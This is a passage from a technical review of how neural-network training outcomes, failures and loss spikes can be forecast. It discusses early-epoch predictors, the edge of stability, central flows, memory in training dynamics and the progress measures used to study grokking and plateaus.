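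The runs differed in learning rate, batch size, weight decay and whether they used batch normalisation. With randomly drawn settings, most runs clearly work or clearly fail, which makes prediction too easy. Naik and colleagues therefore trained a first group of runs with widely varying settings to estimate how the probability of failure depends on the four hyperparameters. They then drew about half of the second group from settings where this probability was close to one half. A run counted as a failure if its loss diverged or its final accuracy was below a limit chosen in advance, such as 45% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Between a third and 40% of the runs failed, depending on the combination.

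Two of the recorded signals come from inside the network. Weight-norm growth is the relative change in the weight norm since the start of training. The gradient signal-to-noise ratio measures how consistently the gradient points the same way across batches. For up to 200,000 randomly chosen weights, the software records the gradient on up to 40 batches per epoch, divides the absolute value of its mean by its standard deviation, and averages these ratios over the weights. Pure noise gives a ratio of about 0.13 with 40 batches, because the mean of 40 random numbers is rarely zero. Naik and colleagues also measured activation saturation once, by default in the second epoch.

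Their main predictor uses gradient-boosted trees, which are small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Its inputs are the four hyperparameters, the saturation measurement and ten statistics for each signal, such as its last value and its slope. Before developing the predictor, they set aside 20% of the hyperparameter settings and used them only for the final test. The table shows how well the predictor forecast final accuracy on runs with those settings. The last column gives the increase in R² from adding the two internal signals to the loss and accuracy curves, measured in a separate comparison on the other 80% of settings.

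| Dataset and network | R² after 1 epoch | R² after 5 epochs | Average error after 5 epochs (percentage points) | R² gain from internal signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.941 | 0.964 | 3.2 | 0.060 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 0.899 | 0.956 | 3.5 | 0.033 |
| CIFAR-10, multilayer perceptron | 0.974 | 0.990 | 1.0 | 0.010 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 | 0.844 | 0.923 | 3.8 | 0.030 |
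| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional network | 0.877 | 0.948 | 2.9 | 0.012 |
| Fashion-MNIST, multilayer perceptron | 0.915 | 0.982 | 1.6 | 0.005 |

The R² values are high partly because final accuracies vary so much. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they have a standard deviation of about 30 points, since many runs end near chance. In a sweep with a standard deviation of only 6 points, errors of the same size would give an R² of about 0.1. The predictor would probably do better than that, because its largest errors are on runs that nearly succeed or nearly fail. Still, these R² values mostly measure how well it separates good runs from bad ones, which is much easier than choosing between good ones.

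The test settings may also have been too similar to those used for fitting. With thousands of settings in a small region of only four dimensions, many test settings have a close neighbour among the runs used for fitting. Naik and colleagues suggest this is one reason a single epoch was enough for good predictions. They also never repeated a setting with a different random seed, so we can't tell from their data how often the same setting succeeds with one seed and fails with another.

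In the held-out data for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 289 runs were still going after five epochs but later failed. The predictor caught 270 of them and raised a false alarm for about 12 of the 493 successful runs. If only 5% of the runs in a sweep failed, about a third of all alarms would be false at the same rates, although an ordinary sweep would also contain fewer borderline cases. Most of the 19 missed failures looked moderately good for five epochs, then levelled off just below the limit or collapsed to near-chance accuracy. Five epochs are a third of each run, so stopping a run then saves at most two thirds of its compute. Naik and colleagues recommend using the predictions to advise a person, not to stop runs automatically.

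### What the internal signals add

All six gains in the last column are larger than the variation between random data splits would explain. The smallest, 0.0046 before rounding, is too small to matter in practice. The largest, 0.060, is more useful and corresponds to a 2.6-point reduction in average error.

Naik and colleagues deliberately left the hyperparameters out of this comparison because they are so informative themselves. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adding the four hyperparameters to the loss and accuracy curves reduced the average error from about 7.5 points to 4.0, a larger reduction than the internal signals achieved. The practical question is how much the internal signals improve predictions that already use both the curves and the hyperparameters.

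Some of the apparent gain from telemetry could come indirectly from the hyperparameters. Quadrupling the batch size halves the noise in the gradient, so the signal-to-noise ratio partly reflects the batch size. A higher learning rate usually makes the weights move further, so weight-norm growth partly reflects the learning rate. Naik and colleagues argue that telemetry still helps once the hyperparameters are included, but the comparison they cite leaves the hyperparameters out.

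Ridge regression, which predicts the outcome from a weighted sum of the inputs and penalizes large weights, was less accurate. After one epoch, it reached an R² of 0.80 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.94 to 0.95 for the tree-based methods. After five epochs, it reached 0.90. Its lower accuracy has two possible explanations. Inputs may interact, as when a learning rate is harmful only with small batches. Or a single input may have a curved effect, as when raising the learning rate helps up to a point and then hurts. Trees can represent both. A model that adds up a separate curve for each input could represent only the second, so fitting one would show how much of the gap comes from interactions.

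Naik and colleagues measured how much the trees rely on each input using permutation importance, which shuffles one input among the runs and measures how much worse the predictions get. The change in training accuracy was by far the most important input. Several weight-norm statistics and the latest signal-to-noise ratio ranked above most statistics of the loss. Activation saturation, learning rate and batch size ranked near the bottom, although adding the hyperparameters had reduced the error more than anything else.

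Naik and colleagues attribute this contradiction mainly to collinearity. If a predictor averages two identical inputs, shuffling one raises the squared error only a quarter as much as shuffling a single input used alone. With ten identical inputs, the figure is 1%. Each signal enters as ten statistics that often move together and also reflect the learning rate and batch size. An input can therefore rank low and still be informative. Shuffling related inputs as a group would give a fairer comparison between, say, the loss and the weight norm.

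### Moving the predictor to other networks and data

Fitting the predictor takes thousands of finished runs, so it is most useful if it also works on networks it was not fitted to. Naik and colleagues therefore fitted it on one combination and tested it unchanged on another. Their main measure is the AUC, which here is the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen run above its own group's median accuracy higher than a randomly chosen run below its group's median. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

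Predictors transferred well between the two convolutional networks on the same dataset, with an AUC of at least 0.979. On CIFAR-10, however, the predictor fitted to ResNet-18 reached only 0.716 on the multilayer perceptron. The reverse direction gave 0.935, and the same pair on Fashion-MNIST gave 0.980. The weak result has not been explained, but Naik and colleagues hypothesize that it occurs because perceptrons reach much lower accuracies on CIFAR-10, so a perceptron that is doing well for its type may look like a convolutional network that is doing badly.

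Changing the dataset mostly shifts the scale of the predictions. The ResNet-18 predictor for CIFAR-10 had an average error of 31 points on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 3.8 for a predictor fitted to Fashion-MNIST. But it still separated the better half of the runs from the worse half with an AUC of 0.922, so a few finished runs on the new dataset might be enough to correct the scale. Changing both dataset and architecture sometimes hurt the predictions less than changing only one, so the effects don't simply add up.

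All of these results come from short runs of small image classifiers, and Naik and colleagues didn't vary the optimiser or the learning-rate schedule. A language model can train for hundreds of thousands of steps and fail near the end, and these experiments can't show whether the first epochs would predict such a failure.

### Forecasting the fine-tuning of language models

In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model on a smaller dataset. They wanted to predict a fine-tuned model's final score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct more than 1,300 times with different datasets and hyperparameters, always using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

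The predictor, again a set of boosted trees, uses 24 features. Fourteen describe the dataset, including its size, its share of near-duplicates and how poorly a language model predicts its text. The other ten come from a probe, a 100-step trial run with the chosen settings. They include the initial loss, how quickly and steadily the loss falls, the mean and variance of the gradient norm, how far the weights move, and how much the loss changes after a small perturbation of the weights. The table shows the root-mean-square error on 370 held-out runs.

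| Information used | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Probe's validation loss, extrapolated | 7.43 |
| Dataset features | 3.50 |
| All ten probe features | 3.38 |
| Slope of the probe's loss curve | 3.33 |
| Results of smaller models | 2.11 |
| Dataset and probe features together | 1.47 |

The probe is clearly useful in combination with the dataset features. But on their own, the ten probe features did no better than the slope of the loss curve, so it is unclear how much the gradient measurements contribute. The dataset features alone explain 96% of the variance in the scores, even though they are the same for every learning rate, so most of the differences between runs must come from the data. The overall error is therefore weak evidence of whether a probe could choose the best learning rate for a particular dataset.

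Luo, Long and colleagues used SHAP to divide each prediction into a sum of contributions from the features. The steadiness of the loss and its flatness around the current weights contributed most, followed by the shares of outliers and near-duplicates in the data, both of which lowered the predicted score. The researchers measured steadiness by the variance of the loss during the probe, which increases with both noise and progress. A loss that falls at a constant rate from 2 to 1 has the same variance as one that makes no progress and fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.29.

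The savings depend on the target score. For a target of 55%, the predictor selects 36% of the candidate runs for full training, keeps 94.5% of the successful ones and saves 58% of the computation. For a target of 70%, which only 2.9% of the runs reach, it selects 8.8% and keeps 84% of the successful ones, so nearly three quarters of the selected runs still fall short. Separate predictors for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-0.5B, fitted to 400 and 450 runs, had errors of 5.0 and 3.8 points, so moving to a new model requires hundreds of new runs and gives less accurate forecasts.

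Luo, Long and colleagues also repaired one bad run. Its predicted score was 21% and its real score was 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. SHAP attributed the low prediction to an unsteady loss, poor flatness, duplicates and outliers. They then lowered the learning rate, changed two optimiser settings, and removed duplicates and outliers from the data. The score rose to 48.7%, so the run was fixable, but because they made all these changes at once, we can't tell which problem had caused the failure.

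### Measurements before the first step

Some forecasts use measurements of the network before any training. In *Towards a Phenomenological Understanding of Neural Networks*, Tovey, Krippendorf and colleagues computed the neural tangent kernel, a table with one row and one column per training example. Each entry is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output for two examples, and describes how strongly learning from one changes the output for the other. They summarised the table by its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, and by the entropy of its eigenvalues, which is high when many eigenvalues are comparably large.

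Networks with a larger initial trace tended to reach a lower test loss on both handwritten digits and car fuel consumption data. Higher entropy also went with a lower loss in fully connected networks, but not in the convolutional network. However, Tovey and colleagues also varied the number of training examples. The trace adds up one positive number per example, so it grows with the dataset, and larger datasets lower the test loss anyway. Tovey and colleagues note that some small datasets with a high trace or entropy did as well as larger ones, which suggests that dataset size doesn't fully explain the lower loss.

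A second experiment kept the number of examples fixed and compared random selection with a method that picks examples unlike those already chosen. The datasets chosen by this method had a higher trace, a higher entropy or both, and led to a lower test loss. This is better evidence, but more varied data could lower the test loss for many reasons, and the trace may only be a sign of the variety.

### Predicting a failure and preventing it

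A variable can predict failure without causing it. In the quadratic model with curvatures of 1 and 0.01, suppose the weight errors start at a = 1 and b = 10 and the learning rate is 2.1. Each step multiplies a by −1.1, so its size grows by 10% per step and training diverges. The growth of a is therefore a good warning sign. Resetting a to 1 or −1 whenever it gets larger would stop the divergence, but the loss would never fall below 0.5. Lowering the learning rate to 1.9 makes a shrink by 10% per step, and the loss falls toward zero.

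To show that a variable predicts failure, researchers need to test its forecasts on runs that were not used to choose the variable or its threshold. They need to measure how often it gives false alarms, how early the alarms come, and whether it predicts failure better than the loss curve and the hyperparameters do. To show that controlling the variable prevents failure, they need to compare pairs of runs that differ only in the control. The controlled runs should fail less often and end with a loss at least as low.

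Teams training large transformers had found that training fails when attention logits, the raw matching scores between queries and keys, grow too large. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, reproduced the failure in small models by raising the learning rate. A logit is the product of a query vector and a key vector, so doubling the weights that produce both makes it four times as large. In these experiments, the logits grew because the queries and keys got longer, not because they pointed more in the same direction.

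Wortsman and colleagues measured how the largest logit changed with model size and extrapolated the trend. They predicted that a larger model, which they had not yet trained, would become unstable at a learning rate of 0.01. They then trained it and confirmed the prediction, though they tested only one new run this way.

The control experiment compared models with and without qk-layernorm, which normalises queries and keys before computing the logits. Models without it diverged at high learning rates, and larger models diverged at lower rates. A model with qk-layernorm and 1.2 billion parameters trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3. Because the comparison covers many learning rates and model sizes, it is strong evidence that qk-layernorm prevents divergence. It is slightly weaker evidence that the size of the logits caused the divergence, because normalising queries and keys also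 changes their gradients.

In 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its language model Kimi K2 with a method that scales down an attention head's query and key weights when the head's largest attention logit exceeds a threshold. For example, halving both sets of weights reduces a logit of 400 to 100. This clipping is narrower than qk-layernorm because it leaves heads below the threshold alone. Showing that clipping kept a run smooth requires a matched run without it, since the run might have gone well anyway.

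The largest logit gives little warning once software caps it at a threshold, and the same applies to weight norms. In *Summer-22B*, Ryu and Han (2025) recorded the size of the weights, gradients and updates in every layer while training a video generator. They scaled the learning rates with μP, a set of rules that also predicts a range for each of these quantities in a healthy run. They treat a layer that leaves its predicted range as an early sign of instability, except for some parameters that are meant to change scale.

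Ryu and Han illustrate the band with one healthy and one unhealthy example. Judging it as an alarm would require knowing how many healthy runs also leave the band and how long before failure the unhealthy runs leave it. Their optimiser rescales each row of most weight matrices to length 1 after every step. The norms of those matrices therefore can't drift, so any warning has to come from the gradients, the updates or the few parameters without this constraint.

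### Forecasting loss spikes

Loss spikes are harder to predict than slow divergence, because a run can look normal until a few steps before a spike. The most detailed evidence comes from *K2-Horizon* (2026), in which the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models published the logs from training six language models. The team counted a spike when the loss exceeded its recent median by more than five times its usual fluctuation. In the largest model, with 375 billion parameters, half of the spikes in the first phase of training lasted four steps or fewer, but some were severe enough that the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and repeated thousands of steps.

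The team tested whether the gradient norm predicts spikes in advance, controlling for the number of recent spikes and the time since the last one. Only gradient norms from the last ten steps before a spike clearly predicted it. In those steps, a one-standard-deviation increase in the log gradient norm multiplied the odds of a spike by 1.9 in the first phase and 1.8 in the second. Gradient norms from 11 to 100 steps earlier did not measurably improve the prediction. The team warns that the late rise may already be part of the spike.

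Even if this signal is real, it is too weak to make a good alarm. The path that led to the final model had 83 spikes in the 210,000 steps of the first phase, or about one in 2,500 steps. When the gradient norm is two standard deviations above normal, the odds of a spike rise by a factor of 3.6, to about one in 700 per step, so nearly all interventions based on it would be unnecessary.

Loss curves are no better at predicting spikes. Four of the models trained on the same collection of text, and their loss curves nearly coincide after rescaling. Yet the models with 3.7, 7, 32 and 36 billion parameters had 225, 403, 100 and 30 spikes, respectively, on the final path. The models with 7 and 32 billion parameters even saw the same batches in the same order. *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models* (2026) similarly reports that ordinary ups and downs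 of the loss depend on the order of the data, whereas spikes depend on both the data order and the initial weights. Training a small model on the same batches first is therefore not enough to predict when spikes will occur in a large run.

The learning-rate schedule may carry more information. In *K2-V2* (2025), on an earlier model from the same team, the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of training, while the learning rate fell along a cosine curve. The smallest K2-Horizon model also had a falling learning rate, and 91% of its spikes came in the first 40% of training. In the runs with a constant peak learning rate, 43% to 67% did. The K2 Team suspects the schedule explains the difference.

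Other researchers have looked for variables more closely tied to a mechanism. Adam divides each update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. If gradients stay small for 1,000 steps, an average that keeps 99.9% of its old value per step falls to about 37% of where it started, and the same gradient then produces an update about 1.6 times as large. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) argues that this can push training past its stability limit. In a transformer with about 10 million parameters, the curvature along the gradient stayed above the limit for a sustained period at each of seven loss spikes. Batch noise made exact prediction difficult, and seven spikes in one run are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. Making the average adapt faster reduced spikes, which supports the explanation, although it also changes every other update.

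The evidence for numerical precision is stronger in one respect, because researchers changed the suspected cause in both directions. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) studied runs that train normally for a long time and then fail permanently. Before the failure, rounding errors grew rapidly in the last layer, which produces the scores for the next word. Lower precision made the failure happen earlier, and higher precision made training more stable. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring numbers are 0.008 apart just above 1 but 0.5 apart near 100, so rounding matters more as the scores grow. Training this layer with SGD and momentum instead of AdamW, a version of Adam, slowed the growth of the scores and also improved stability.

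Forecasts from the first epochs can miss failures that develop later. Wortsman and colleagues found that runaway growth in output scores appears towards the end of training, unlike runaway growth in attention logits. A 100-step probe would probably miss this growth in output scores, so long runs need monitoring throughout.

An intervention that prevents spikes can also make training worse overall. In *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025), greatly reducing the learning rate prevented spikes in a chemistry model, but training became slower and ended with a higher loss. This result is also weak evidence about what causes spikes, because the learning rate affects almost everything in training. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) still lists the mechanism of spikes in large runs as an open problem.

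Restarting a large run from checkpoints can help test possible causes of a loss spike. Near step 199,555, the loss of the largest K2-Horizon model jumped from about 0.9 to 18. The team resumed from step 199,500 several times, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked within the next few steps. The team then went back to step 196,000, and training passed this point without a spike. Four later restarts from the new checkpoint at step 199,500 also passed it without a spike. If the batches were the same, something in the saved weights or in Adam's running averages must have made the spike likely at least 38 steps in advance, when the gradient norm was not useful for predicting it.

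One can restart training from a checkpoint saved before the spike, change a single suspected cause, and see whether the spike returns. If it normally returns in five out of six restarts, a change that had no effect would still give three restarts in a row without a spike about once in 200 times. Restarts with the change should alternate with unchanged ones, since in this run clearing one spike led to others a few hundred steps later.

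## Where locality fails: curvature, memory and hidden variables

The K2 Team's restarts suggest that a network's saved state can make a loss spike likely before the gradient norm is useful for predicting it. Forecasts from a few logged variables can fail because a linear or quadratic approximation around the current weights breaks down, or because the variables leave out part of the state, so their current values don't determine what happens next.

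### Training at the stability limit

A quadratic approximation fails most visibly when the learning rate is too large for the curvature. Along a direction with curvature h, the loss is ½hx², where x is the distance from the minimum. One step of gradient descent turns x into

(1 − ηh)x

The distance shrinks only if 1 − ηh lies between −1 and 1, so h must be below 2/η. For a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200. At a curvature of 190, each step multiplies x by −0.9. At 210, each step multiplies it by −1.1, so the weight jumps back and forth across the minimum and is nearly 14,000 times as far from it after 100 steps. In a quadratic loss with many directions, each direction evolves separately, and training is stable only if the sharpness, the largest curvature, is below 2/η.

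Real networks reach this limit and keep training, as Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) showed in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using full-batch gradient descent. At a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness rose until it reached 200. The weights then began to oscillate along the steepest direction, as the quadratic approximation predicts. For about 200 steps the oscillations were too small to matter, and the loss continued to fall smoothly before it spiked.

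In a quadratic loss, the oscillations would have grown without limit. Instead, the network recovered, and its loss kept falling over the long run, with many short rises. The sharpness stayed at or just above 200. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability, and Simon and colleagues count it among the simple empirical laws of deep learning.

The learning rate determines where the sharpness settles. When Cohen, Kaur and colleagues cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of a run, the sharpness immediately started to rise again and stopped at the new limit of 300.

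Avoiding the regime altogether requires a small learning rate, which slows training. In a convolutional network trained with extremely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to about 2,228, so staying below the limit would require a learning rate under 0.0009. A smaller network needed 3,700 steps at a learning rate low enough to avoid the limit, compared with 1,000 at a higher rate.

The sharpness rises less in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With the cross-entropy loss, it usually falls at the end of training. With small batches, it doesn't settle at any fixed value, although the learning rate and batch size still affect it strongly.

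A forecaster who relies on the quadratic approximation would therefore correctly predict when the oscillations begin, but would then expect the run to diverge.

### Why the oscillations stop growing

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain the recovery by including third derivatives of the loss, which describe how the curvature changes from place to place. Suppose the loss near the limit contains the term

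½(200 + y)x²

where x is the displacement along the steepest direction and y is the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 200. The slope of this term with respect to y is ½x², so gradient descent pushes y down whenever x is large. The sign of x flips at every step, but x² is always positive, so the pushes add up.

For a general loss, two more numbers are needed. Let α be the rate at which ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and let β be the squared length of the gradient of the sharpness. To a good approximation,

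new x = −(1 + ηy)x
new y = y + η(α − ½βx²)

These equations produce a cycle. The sharpness first rises steadily because x is small. Once y is positive, the oscillations grow exponentially. When x² exceeds 2α/β, they start to lower the sharpness, and they shrink again after y becomes negative. Ecologists use similar equations for predators and prey. Here the sharpness corresponds to the prey and the oscillations to the predators.

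The cycle depends on oscillations too small to see in the loss. In the continuous version of these equations, an oscillation that is at 1% of its balancing size, √(2α/β), when the sharpness crosses the limit peaks at 3.4 times the balancing size. One that starts at 0.1% peaks at 4.1 times, because the sharpness has more time to rise before the oscillation pushes it down. The extra loss is proportional to x², so the smaller start produces a loss spike about 40% higher. At the crossing, the oscillations add at most a ten-thousandth of the loss they add at the balancing size, so someone watching the loss could not tell the two cases apart.

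Damian and colleagues assume that only one direction is unstable. Several directions usually become unstable during training, and their oscillations affect each other. With k unstable directions, the number of interacting quantities grows roughly as k², and the behaviour is often chaotic.

### Central flows

For many purposes, one doesn't need to predict each oscillation. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, instead predict the smoothed path of the weights, averaged over the oscillations. The average of x is zero, so its direct effect cancels out. The average of x², which they call σ², does not cancel. On average, the weights follow

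dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

where S is the sharpness and ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the weights. The oscillations therefore have the same effect as a penalty on sharpness.

The strength of the penalty follows from the fact that the sharpness stops rising at 2/η. Only one value of σ² exactly cancels its natural rise:

σ² = 2α/β

This is the oscillation size that gives balance in the equations above. The resulting equation is called the central flow. It reduces to gradient flow when no direction is unstable. When several directions are unstable, a small covariance matrix replaces σ², and similar conditions determine its entries.

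The central flow separates the measured loss into two parts. One is the loss at the smoothed weights, which Cohen, Damian and colleagues prove never increases along the flow. The other comes from the oscillations and equals σ²/η for one unstable direction. With η = 0.01 and σ² = 0.0001, the oscillations add 0.01 to the loss and (2/η)²σ² = 4 to the squared gradient norm. If the squared norm at the smoothed weights is 0.04, the logged value will be about 4.04, and predictions from it of how fast the loss will fall will be wrong by a factor of at least 100. Song and colleagues found a similar error in SGD, where batch noise pushed the weights up the sides of the valley, but the error here occurs without any noise.

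Cohen, Damian and colleagues compared the central flow with real training for six architectures, including a convolutional network, a transformer and a vision transformer. They used part of CIFAR-10 and an artificial sorting task. The real weights generally stayed close to the central flow and moved much further from gradient flow. The central flow also predicted the variance of the oscillations along each unstable direction, even though the individual oscillations looked erratic.

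This is strong evidence that the size of the oscillations is a missing variable, but it doesn't provide a short closed set of variables. The central flow still tracks every weight, and computing it requires third derivatives, which is practical only for small networks. It doesn't yet cover small batches or momentum. It is less accurate for ReLU networks, at high learning rates and often with cross-entropy loss. At very high learning rates, real runs sometimes diverge mid-training but the central flow never does, so it can't predict these failures.

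A moving average of the weights is an easily computed substitute for the smoothed path. Comparing the loss at the current and averaged weights gives a rough estimate of how much the oscillations contribute to the loss. This requires one more copy of the weights and an occasional forward pass.

### How far a linear approximation holds

Another approximation replaces the network's output with a linear function of the weights, based on the output's derivatives at one moment of training. The neural tangent kernel then stays constant, and the rest of training becomes a regression problem with a known solution. In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) tested this approximation by training ResNet-20 normally on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 up to different epochs, then freezing the derivatives and training the linearised version.

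Linearising at the start of training gave poor results. Waiting three or four epochs before linearising reduced the error by at least a factor of three. The researchers had to wait until between epoch 30 and epoch 90 to match the error that normal training reached after 200 epochs. They also stopped the linearised training at its lowest test error, which favours it in the comparison.

The kernel changed very quickly during the first few epochs, then more slowly but at a steady rate, even when the learning rate was constant. A very low learning rate didn't make the early approximation accurate, so large steps are not the only reason it fails.

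A linear approximation made at the start of training misses the period in which the network learns most of its useful features. One made later can predict the final error, but the approximation and the full network may reach that error by different paths. A forecaster can recompute the approximation every few epochs, but each new one describes only the weights reached so far.

### A missing variable becomes memory

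Locality in time fails when the log omits a variable that matters. In the quadratic model with curvatures of 1 and 0.01, the loss L and the squared gradient norm G form a closed set. If nobody records G, one can eliminate it by differentiating dL/dt = −G and substituting the equation for dG/dt:

L″ + 2.02L′ + 0.04L = 0

The loss now depends on its rate of change as well as its value. Estimating that rate from a log requires at least one earlier reading.

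One can also solve the equation for G and insert the result into the equation for L. This gives

dL/dt = −G(0)e^(−2.02t) − 0.04 ∫ e^(−2.02(t−s)) L(s) ds

where the integral runs over all times s from 0 to t. The factor 0.04e^(−2.02(t−s)) is a memory kernel, which states how much the loss at an earlier time s affects its rate of change now. After one unit of time, this influence has fallen to 13% of its initial value, and after two units to 2%. A forecaster who lacks G therefore needs only a short stretch of the loss curve.

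Omitting L instead of G has a different effect. Since L(t) is L(0) minus the integral of G, the equation for the gradient norm becomes

dG/dt = −2.02G + 0.04L(0) − 0.04 ∫ G(s) ds

Here every past value of G counts equally. Two recent readings of G would still be enough if measurements were perfect, because they determine its rate of change and therefore L, but a long record is much more useful when the readings are noisy. How far back one has to look thus depends on which variable is missing, and it is further for variables that change slowly.

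In a network with many different curvatures, eliminating every variable except the loss gives a memory kernel that is a sum of many exponentials. If their decay rates are widely spread, this sum can fall like a power law, and no fixed window of past steps captures all of it. The multi-power law includes this kind of memory explicitly by adding up the delayed effects of all past learning-rate reductions.

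### Memory in very wide networks

Memory also appears in exact theories of networks that learn features. Dynamical mean-field theory, which physicists developed for disordered materials such as certain magnets, describes a very wide network through one typical unit in each layer. One unit per layer is enough because, in the limit of infinite width, averages over units no longer vary between runs.

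The memory comes from using the same random weights twice. The forward pass multiplies a layer's activations by a weight matrix W, and the backward pass multiplies the error signals by the transpose of W. Those error signals change the activations of the layer below, which pass through W again at later steps. A unit's input at step t therefore includes a term that depends on the error signals it sent back at earlier steps.

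The theory splits this input into two parts. The first behaves like Gaussian noise that is correlated across steps. The second is the echo, and a memory kernel gives its strength for every pair of earlier and later steps. Both parts depend on averages over the units, which depend on both parts. Theorists therefore guess the averages, simulate typical units, recompute the averages and repeat until they stop changing.

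This explains why Zavatone-Veth and colleagues note that the current similarities between activations are not enough to predict training. The theory also needs similarities between activations at different times. With 10 examples and 100 time points, the table of these similarities for a single layer has a million entries, and with 1,000 time points it has 100 million. Its size doesn't depend on the width of the network but grows with the square of the length of the run. The memory disappears only in the limit where features hardly change, because the tangent kernel is then constant and the network's current outputs on the training examples determine their next values.

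### Momentum and optimiser state

Some memory is built into the training algorithm. With momentum, the optimiser keeps a velocity v. Each step changes v to βv − ηg and then adds it to the weights, where g is the gradient, η is the learning rate and β is the fraction of the old velocity kept. Suppose a single weight is at x = 1, with a curvature of 1, η = 0.1 and β = 0.9. The loss is 0.5 and the gradient norm is 1 whatever the velocity, but the next loss depends on the velocity. It is 0.10 if v = −0.5, 0.405 if v = 0, and 0.91 if v = 0.5.

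Momentum also changes the stability limit. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues show that the limit is (2 + 2β)/η for Polyak momentum, the standard form, and that value divided by 1 + 2β for Nesterov momentum, a common variant. With a learning rate of 0.01 and β = 0.9, the limits are 380 for Polyak and about 136 for Nesterov, compared with 200 for plain gradient descent. A sharpness of 250 is therefore stable with Polyak momentum but too high for the other two methods. In their experiments, the sharpness rose to each method's limit and levelled off there.

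Adaptive optimisers have a longer memory. RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, divides each gradient component by the square root of a running average of its past squares. Suppose this average keeps 99% of its old value at each step and has settled at 1. One gradient ten times the usual size raises it to 1.99, so the following steps are about 30% smaller than they would have been. The effect fades over roughly 100 steps. Two networks with identical weights will therefore train at different speeds if only one has just had an unusually large gradient.

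Cohen, Damian and colleagues conclude that the central flow for RMSProp must include the running average as a separate variable, because the same weights can occur with many different averages. They also found that this memory often becomes unimportant, because some time after training reaches the edge of stability, the average tends to settle at a value that the current weights determine. A simpler equation that always uses this settled value predicted the path reasonably well over moderate periods, though less accurately than the full version.

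Optimiser state is the easiest missing variable to log because the software already stores it. Computing the length of the velocity or the typical size of the running averages takes one pass over the stored values and introduces no sampling error.

### Progress that the loss doesn't show

A network can also come steadily closer to a solution while its loss stays flat. The sparse parity problem is an extreme case. The input is a string of random bits, and the correct answer depends on whether a small hidden subset of them contains an odd or even number of 1s. If three bits are relevant, knowing any two doesn't help in guessing the answer, so partial knowledge doesn't lower the loss.

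In 2022 Barak and colleagues trained several kinds of networks on this problem. The loss stayed at chance level for a long time and then fell suddenly. Their analysis showed that the gradient contains a weak, consistent signal in favour of the right bits from the start, so SGD was gradually learning these bits even though it appeared to be searching at random. The signal is much smaller than the batch noise in any one step, but it adds up faster. If it is a hundredth of the size of the noise, the accumulated signal overtakes the accumulated noise after about 10,000 steps. Barak and colleagues tracked this progress by recording the largest change in any weight since initialisation, which grew while the loss was still flat.

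Delayed generalisation, or grokking, hides progress in a similar way. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer that had learned addition modulo 113 and found that it represents the numbers as waves of a few frequencies and adds them using trigonometric identities. They used this to design two progress measures. One is the loss when only those frequencies contribute to the output, which shows how well the general method works by itself. The other is the training loss when those frequencies are removed, which shows how much the network can still rely on memorised answers.

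Both measures changed gradually between roughly epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while the ordinary test loss improved little. The test loss fell only after that, as weight decay removed the memorised solution, so its seemingly sudden drop was mostly the end of a slow process.

However, Nanda and colleagues could define these measures only because they had already worked out how a trained network solved the task. Researchers can use the measures to monitor new runs on modular addition, but not on a task whose solution nobody knows. The largest weight change can be measured without knowing the solution, but it can also grow for reasons unrelated to future success. Nobody has a progress measure that is both general and specific enough to predict which ability a large model will acquire next.

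### Plateaus between saddles

The length of some plateaus can be calculated in advance. A saddle is a point where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions. Networks with very small initial weights often pass from one saddle to the next, so their loss alternates between plateaus and sharp drops.

A model with two independent pairs of weights shows how this works. One pair has a product that should equal 2, and the other has a product that should equal 0.5, so the loss is

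½(2 − a₁w₁)² + ½(0.5 − a₂w₂)²

If all four weights start at 0.001, gradient flow makes the first pair grow as e^(2t) and the second as e^(0.5t) while they are small. The first product reaches half its target at about t = 3.6, and the loss falls from about 2.1 to 0.125. The loss then stays almost constant until the second product reaches half its target at t = 13.1.

Starting with weights ten times smaller delays the two falls to t = 4.8 and t = 17.7. The length of each plateau depends on the targets, which determine how fast each pair grows, and the initial weights, which determine how far it has to grow. The loss on the plateau is little help in predicting when the plateau will end. Between t = 6 and t = 8 the loss falls by only 1%, but the gradient norm grows by a factor of 2.7. Without noise, this growth would be a good warning that the plateau is about to end, but the noise from small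 batches could easily hide it.

In 2025 Kunin and colleagues generalised this calculation to two-layer networks with small initial weights, in a theory called alternating gradient flows. It divides the hidden units into dormant ones, whose weights are still tiny, and active ones. While the loss is flat, the weights of each dormant unit turn towards the direction that best matches the network's remaining errors and grow, until one unit becomes active. The active units then quickly adjust to reduce the loss, which changes the remaining errors, and the process repeats. The theory uses the data and the initial weights to predict the order, timing and size of the falls in the loss.

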